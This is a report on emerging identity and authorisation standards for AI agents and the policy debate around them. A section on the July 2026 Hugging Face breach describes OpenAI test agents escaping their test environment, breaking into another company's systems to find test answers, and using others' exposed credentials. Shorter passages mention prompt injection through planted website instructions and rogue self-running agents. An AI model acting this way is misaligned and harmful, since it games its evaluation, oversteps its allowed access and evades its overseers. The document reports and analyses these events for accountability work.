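A second working group, Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), deals with how running software proves its identity to other software. By September 2026 it had adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft written by people at companies including Amazon's cloud business, Okta and OpenAI. The IETF lists the original draft as replaced by a working-group draft.

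Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a piece of running software. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and a credential, preferably short-lived, that is tied to a secret key. The credential must never be exposed to the language model inside the agent, because an attacker could get the model to reveal it. OAuth then handles the user's permission. They build the scheme from existing standards and complain that other projects keep reinventing them. Their scheme therefore probably resembles Chan's agent IDs because both address the same problem, not because it draws on his work.

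Their identifier does not always single out an instance, because they allow agents to use SPIFFE, an established identity system for workloads in which several copies doing the same job can share one identifier. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this at a joint session of IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. She writes that people have not always been very precise about whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

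Work on tracing whole delegation chains is at a much earlier stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a May 2026 request for a session to form a new group, argues that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but that nobody can reliably connect the user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions and the resulting action across companies. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the same month, aims to let investigators reconstruct all of this, even if the chain changes along the way.

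The IETF declined the request in July, but AUDIT got a session at IETF 127. The agenda describes an exploratory meeting rather than a working group, bans presentations of solutions, and gives the longest slot to discussing what the group should cover. So work on AUDIT, the idea closest to following the €500 through all three agents, was still at the stage of deciding what problem to solve.

Flanagan is less worried about wasteful competition between standards bodies. In October, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C, the web's main standards body, than one might expect. Microsoft, Okta and others also sell products for managing agents' identities. However, the OpenID white paper found in 2025 that these products worked together only to a limited extent, the problem Chan and colleagues had warned about.

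### How agents sign web requests

Many agents use ordinary websites through a browser and may never use OAuth. The OpenID white paper cites OpenAI's Operator as an agent whose clicks a website can hardly distinguish from its user's. Websites that block bots aggressively may therefore shut out useful agents along with harmful ones.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, lets agents identify themselves to such sites. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key, and the agent's software signs selected parts of each web request with the matching private key. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature, much as a client checks a signed A2A Agent Card. The check still works if the agent moves to another network, unlike a block based on internet addresses.

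The security of a signed request depends on which parts the software signs. WIMSE has its own version of request signing for traffic between workloads, and Kasselman and colleagues note that signing the path of a request does not protect the name of the website. If the software leaves the name out of the signature, a dishonest site might pass the signed request on to another site. Someone could also copy a signed request and send it again, so services need short time limits and unique labels to spot repeats.

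The OAuth group is considering the same kind of signature to make stolen tokens less useful. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares many current tokens to cash, since anyone who steals one can often use it. A proposal the group discussed in September would require software to also sign with a key that matches the token.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the web companies Cloudflare and Vercel are collaborating on Web Bot Auth with Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents. An OpenAI employee co-wrote the WIMSE draft, but that is not evidence that OpenAI's agents sign their requests.

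Web Bot Auth comes close to Chan's suggestion that websites use their anti-bot tools against agents without a valid ID, though website owners had been trying to sort good bots from bad ones long before he made it. Its signature identifies only the company running the agent, which is much less than Chan wanted. A site that sees abuse can complain to that company or block all of its agents, including those of innocent customers. The white paper predicts a two-tier web in which recognised agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

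### The August 2026 workshop's registry

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report a more ambitious design from a workshop on 8 and 9 August, attended by 25 people from AI companies, universities, standards bodies and regulators. Gillian Hadfield co-hosted the workshop and is a senior author of Chan's 2025 paper, so the design develops the agenda and is not an outside endorsement of it.

Each agent would register with a third party, which ties it to a legally responsible person or company and gives it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a stranger but can be traced to someone by the registry. The comparison is inexact because "pairwise" in identity systems usually means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, while a licence plate is the same for everyone. Two shops with different identifiers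 for an agent could not match their records by comparing them.

The registry would also hold an "agent profile" listing the models behind the agent, the tests they have been through and the agent's provider. The profile would name the principal, state what the agent may do and who authorised it, and include further details depending on the industry.

Counterparties would choose how much to check. A website could ignore identity, a shop could confirm only that an identifier exists, and a bank could ask about the agent's authority to move a large sum. A neutral third party could keep the most sensitive data in escrow and disclose it only through due process after an agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start on this with existing standards, without new laws or a new public body.

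With the registry included, the schemes answer the four questions as follows:

| Scheme | Which software? | Which instance? | For whom? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP access token | The client software, through its ID | No | The user's account | Yes, at one server |
| Signed A2A Agent Card | The service, if the client trusts the key | No | No | No |
| South and colleagues' three tokens | Yes, in as much detail as the agent-ID token gives | If the agent ID is unique to it | Yes | Yes |
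| WIMSE identifier | Yes | If each copy has its own | No, left to OAuth | No, left to OAuth |
| Web Bot Auth | Only the company running it | No | No | No |
| Workshop registry | Yes, in the profile | If each copy registers | Yes, but usually hidden | Yes, in the profile |

### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

Flanagan objects that the information that makes an agent trustworthy may expose the person behind it. Web tracking already shows that someone visited several airlines' websites. An agent's instructions could show that the same person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, has a limited budget, and is going to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. No single company in the transaction needs all of that. But if agents pass along identifiers, intentions and permissions so that others will trust them, someone may be able to combine these details.

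The objection is strongest against the most thorough schemes. AUDIT is meant to connect the user's intent with each delegation and action across companies, and a data broker could use that record as well as an investigator could. Because nobody knows beforehand which booking will go wrong, the system has to collect evidence about everyone's. Some people can't avoid this collection by doing without an agent. One of Flanagan's examples is a disabled person who needs help to use websites.

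Chan's 2025 paper responds to this concern with a trusted intermediary that keeps the user's name confidential and releases it only when there is a good reason. The workshop's pseudonyms also make it harder for counterparties to combine their records on a user. Together, these measures protect well against a shop that wants to know more about its customers than it needs to. They protect less well against identification through the details of the transaction, since an airline needs the passenger's name whatever identifier the agent uses, and a card number or delivery address can link two purchases just as well as an identifier can.

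They also move part of the risk to the registry. If every shop asks the registry to confirm an identifier, the registry learns which shops each agent has visited. Hadfield and colleagues recognise the danger of central registries and want strict limits on the data they collect. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, the verifiable credential, which is a signed statement that the agent carries and can show only the necessary part of. The shop need not contact the registry each time, but then it may not learn that a credential has been cancelled. South and colleagues concede that matching OAuth's revocation with such credentials would take further work. Escrow also raises a legal question, because the user, the shop and the registry may be in three countries, and the workshop's proposal does not specify which country's courts could open the file.

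### Copied agents and agents that never register

Hadfield and colleagues want IDs that work for agents that people copy, split or merge, and that may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They call for a record of each agent's ancestry but do not explain how to keep one. If someone copies an agent together with its secret key, both copies can present the same identifier, and the registry cannot show which of them placed an order. Special hardware can make keys harder to copy, though Kasselman and colleagues leave it optional. Registering every copy separately would solve the problem for honest operators, but it would require a great many registrations for agents that finish their work in less than a second. Merging is harder still, because if two people's agents become one, the registry needs a rule for which person is responsible for its next purchase.

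The workshop's design makes asking for an ID optional, so an agent that never registers escapes the scheme wherever nobody asks. People eventually traced the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues expect future attackers to hide better. They also worry about AI systems that run themselves on poorly monitored computers and have no principal to register.

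They propose requiring more identification for consequential steps such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials. A rogue agent would probably need money and computing power, so these are sensible places to check. An agent could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, so they suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse it unless a human has authorised its use. This is a system-level intervention, and it would fail when an agent's training has not worked, which is the case Chan wanted infrastructure to address.

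## The response from governments and commentators

Chan mostly advises governments to watch and wait. In his essay on their role, he argues that companies will build most agent infrastructure for their own reasons. He cites Google's A2A as an example, so the essay dates from April 2025 or later. American agencies have since begun working on agent identity, but mainly for agents that an organisation runs itself, whereas Chan started from the problem of dealing with strangers' agents.

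### Where Chan expects companies to fall short

Chan argues that customer demand gives developers good reason to let users limit an agent's spending, preview its actions and reverse its mistakes, since people are more likely to use an agent with these controls. He adds that websites want to keep out spam without turning away paying customers, and that the companies selling them anti-bot tools can profit by telling useful agents from harmful ones.

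Customers don't always get what they want, though. A company might set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo button for some actions. Chan points to credit cards, where regulation made it easier to dispute fraudulent charges. His forecast looks weakest so far on undoing actions, since neither MCP nor A2A has a general undo command, although individual products can still offer one.

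Hardly anyone chooses an agent for its effect on society as a whole, so Chan expects companies to do less about systemic risks. For example, if several businesses manage their inventory with the same company's agent, an attacker could hijack all of their agents at once by planting a malicious instruction on a supplier's website. AI companies could pool anonymised data on their agents' behaviour to spot such failures, and a "circuit breaker" could suspend agents in an emergency, as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices swing too far. But rivals may share too little information for this to work. In finance, the US government standardised circuit breakers after the crash of 1987 and created a council to monitor financial stability after the crisis of 2008. Both examples support Chan's view that governments may need to address systemic risks, but they count against his advice to wait, because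 the government acted only after the damage each time.

In his view, the only task that clearly requires governments now is helping to verify agents' official IDs. A business may want its agent to show such an ID to suppliers. Private contractors can write the software, but the government must give suppliers a way to check that it signed the ID, such as a public key. This would cost little where digital government IDs already exist.

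Otherwise Chan recommends that governments monitor whether infrastructure is secure, whether competing systems work together, and whether it is neutral, meaning that it works well for everyone's agents. A platform might, for instance, secretly exempt its favourite agents from anti-bot checks or let them send more requests than others. Consumer protection agencies could test for this, and statistical agencies could measure how widely people use agents. If serious failures came to light, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate the companies, or set up institutions to provide the infrastructure. Chan thinks bringing companies together may be worthwhile anyway, but he sees no case for significant intervention at present.

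He admits that he assumes companies respond more or less rationally to incentives, when a large platform may just be slow. Governments might not do better, because they may lack the technical skill and people may avoid a government system for fear of surveillance. A bigger gap is that he does not say what evidence would justify stronger action, and leaves that to future work. A government that followed his advice could discover that a platform favoured its own agents and still not know whether that was bad enough to regulate.

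### NIST begins inside the organisation

The agenda has reached a policy audience. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, posted Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper on its website that May. Seth Lazar, a co-author, is a nonresident scholar there. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, so the posting is evidence that the paper circulated but doesn't show that any official body adopted it.

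In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to AI agents. In the concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked the public what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should last only as long as a task, and how to tie each action back to a human's authorisation. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. NIST would build an example in its laboratories with commercial products and publish a practical guide.

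Much of this overlaps with Chan's attribution function, but the concept paper does not cite him. It relies on the identity industry's standards and NIST's own guidelines, so NIST probably reached similar ideas independently.

The concept paper also sets aside the case that matters most to Chan, external agents from untrusted sources. It covers agents that work inside an organisation, for example managing staff calendars or writing software, though later phases could include agents that deal with the public. Booth and colleagues explain that organisations can control and observe internal agents more closely. That makes the project more manageable, but by Chan's reasoning, companies already have strong incentives to control the agents they use, so NIST has started where they need the least help.

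NIST came closer to Chan's proposals in August. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws on public comments about the concept paper, the security engineer Bill Fisher wrote that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. This amounts to an agent ID with identity binding. Fisher doesn't mention Chan and presents the idea as an old security rule. People should not share passwords, because then nobody can tell who did what, but many now give theirs to agents.

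Fisher concedes that the rule is harder to apply to consumers. A shop has little or no control over how its customers' agents identify themselves, and if customers share their passwords with their agents, the shop may not be able to tell them apart. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. Fisher expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

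The post also warns against relying too much on human approval. Fisher shares South and colleagues' worry that people approve requests without reading them, and adds that attackers already exploit this by bombarding people with login requests until they accept one. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which moves from bad habits to design principles.

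### Registries and incident response

Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, called in August 2026 for a common identity system that would include AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Cossa said security had been moving towards giving users as little access as possible, but people now give agents everything they need to work independently. The government had no unified identity system across agencies, and Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools that autumn. Nothing in these remarks suggests that they drew on Chan's work. They concern what agents may do on government systems, a much narrower problem than the one Chan describes.

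Cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) gave similar advice in joint guidance in 2026. As Enterprise Security Tech summarises it, organisations should enforce cryptographic identity controls and keep a trusted registry of all their active agents. One danger is an "orphaned" agent that keeps its broad access after everyone has stopped supervising it. Radiant Logic's *Five Eyes on Agentic AI* interprets the guidance as endorsing a federated registry of agent identities, but Radiant Logic is a vendor in this market. An organisation's list of its own agents resembles the registry from the August workshop, but strangers could consult the workshop's registry before dealing with an agent.

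In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) listed ten practices for incidents involving rogue agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). They overlap with Chan's response function and include incident reporting, which MCP and A2A lack. The practices are voluntary, so someone harmed by another company's agent cannot count on that company to follow them. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) complains that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

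### Labels in Europe and companies run by agents

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The European Commission first proposed this duty in 2021, before Chan's papers on agents, so it cannot have come from them. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the duty from 2 August 2026.

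An agent that phones a restaurant would have to disclose that it is an AI. It is less clear that this duty to disclose applies to an agent that fills in a shop's order form, because that agent may never encounter a person. Even the restaurant would learn only that an agent was involved, which is the simplest kind of identifier in *Visibility into AI Agents*. It would not learn which instance was calling, or for whom.

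Chan's institute, GovAI, has since studied how the article applies to agents. His GovAI profile page lists *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, which starts from the worry that agents' online activities could distort what people believe and do. Any influence would therefore be on how officials interpret the law.

Other politicians have proposed changing who can be held responsible for what agents do. Hadfield and colleagues reported in August that Argentina's Congress was considering a proposal by President Javier Milei to allow companies that humans own but only agents run. Delaware had introduced a similar proposal the month before. Anyone dealing with such an agent could sue the company, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might use these companies to escape liability. They add that existing negligence, property and corporate law can hold people accountable.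 Agents would still need identification under the proposals, because a victim would have to connect an agent's actions to the right company.

### Tracing the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. The companies' statements make it possible to follow how the victim learned whose agents they were:

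- **11 to 13 July:** The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the breach. The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and could reconstruct what the agents did, but it did not know which model powered them. It reported the breach to law enforcement.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network.
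- **20 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in its investigation. It then determined that the two incidents were probably connected.
- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted that its models were responsible.

The programmer Simon Willison adds, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 16 July, without realising that its own agents were behind it. On 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials, which is how OpenAI recognised the connection. So the companies established responsibility by comparing their findings, without any identifier that Hugging Face could have read from the agents.

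OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face's post. OpenAI's own dates partly reconcile the two accounts, because they show that its staff found suspicious activity in their own network, but three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach.

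An agent ID would probably not have helped Hugging Face directly. The agents had no reason to present one, and Hugging Face never agreed to deal with them. The agents also used other people's exposed credentials, including those for four accounts on four other services, so account names could have led investigators to innocent people.

Staff at OpenAI also identified whose agents were involved, but did not realise how serious the behaviour was. OpenAI's later technical report describes an alert on 27 June, before the breach. Staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

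IDs might have been more useful at the ordinary web services that the agents used without breaking in. If those services had required an ID from every agent, they could have turned these agents away or kept a record that led to OpenAI, though they would first have had to recognise them as agents. A shared system for incident reports, another part of Chan's programme, might also have saved time, because a report of an unexplained attack by agents could have gone to every large AI developer with a request to check its own tests.

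Names can also mislead investigators. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account of the third parties on 30 July. An unknown third party had deployed outside software labelled "CyberGym", after an existing project, but it differed from that project's own version. An unverified agent ID could cause the same confusion.

Once OpenAI had come forward, it was fairly clear who was accountable, because OpenAI had built the models, run them and set the task. Unlike in the cheesecake example, there was no separate user or deployer to share the blame. The legal consequences were less clear. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent, and that it was uncertain whether the company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

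### Disputes over who must identify an agent

Some commentators want stricter rules than Chan does. In its comments to NIST, the identity company SpruceID argued that every working agent needs a unique identifier traceable to a legally responsible person, and that attribution cannot be optional when actions have consequences. Chan and colleagues had concluded that identity binding would not suit every use of agents. SpruceID has a commercial interest in a requirement, but agents like those that broke into Hugging Face would have had no reason to join an optional system. A legal requirement would miss them too unless services also detected and refused agents without an ID.

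Hadfield and colleagues also go further than Chan's essay, although Hadfield is one of his co-authors. They discuss heavy regulation of agents' access to payment systems, with procedures for freezing the accounts of rogue agents, but warn that strict limits could drive agents to less regulated alternatives. They also want AI companies to publish "model deployment cards" regularly, perhaps every quarter, with figures on misuse, cheating and attempts to escape. These cards would give governments some of the information they need for the monitoring Chan recommends.

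Readers who commented on NIST's August post doubted that identity is enough. One pointed out that after an agent gets permission, it can switch tools or pass work to another agent, so it may drift from what its user wanted even while all identities and permissions remain valid. Another objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Both comments are good reasons not to treat an agent ID as a guarantee of good behaviour, though neither is about Chan, whose programme includes oversight layers to address this problem.

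Flanagan, whose main concern is the user's privacy, suggests first asking why anyone needs to identify an agent. For example, someone deciding who should pay for a trip that went over budget needs to know who authorised what. A website that only wants to offer agents a more convenient format may not need to identify them.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, listed on Chan's profile page, concerns the surge in demand for public services when agents make applying easier. Measures against the surge may reduce fair access. For example, a benefits office that blocked unidentified agents could shut out people who depend on an agent to complete the forms.

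Identification can also serve a platform's commercial interests. Flanagan notes that agents threaten some business models when they compare prices and buy things without their users seeing an advertisement. This is part of the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary browser. Amazon argued that software that buys things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to deal with it. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user and has the user's permissions, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing people advertisements.

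Chan's essay partly supports each side. He expects some platforms to require agents to identify themselves, but he also warns that a company with its own agents may favour them, and Amazon has its own shopping agents. If Comet's agent carried an ID, Amazon could recognise and block it more easily.
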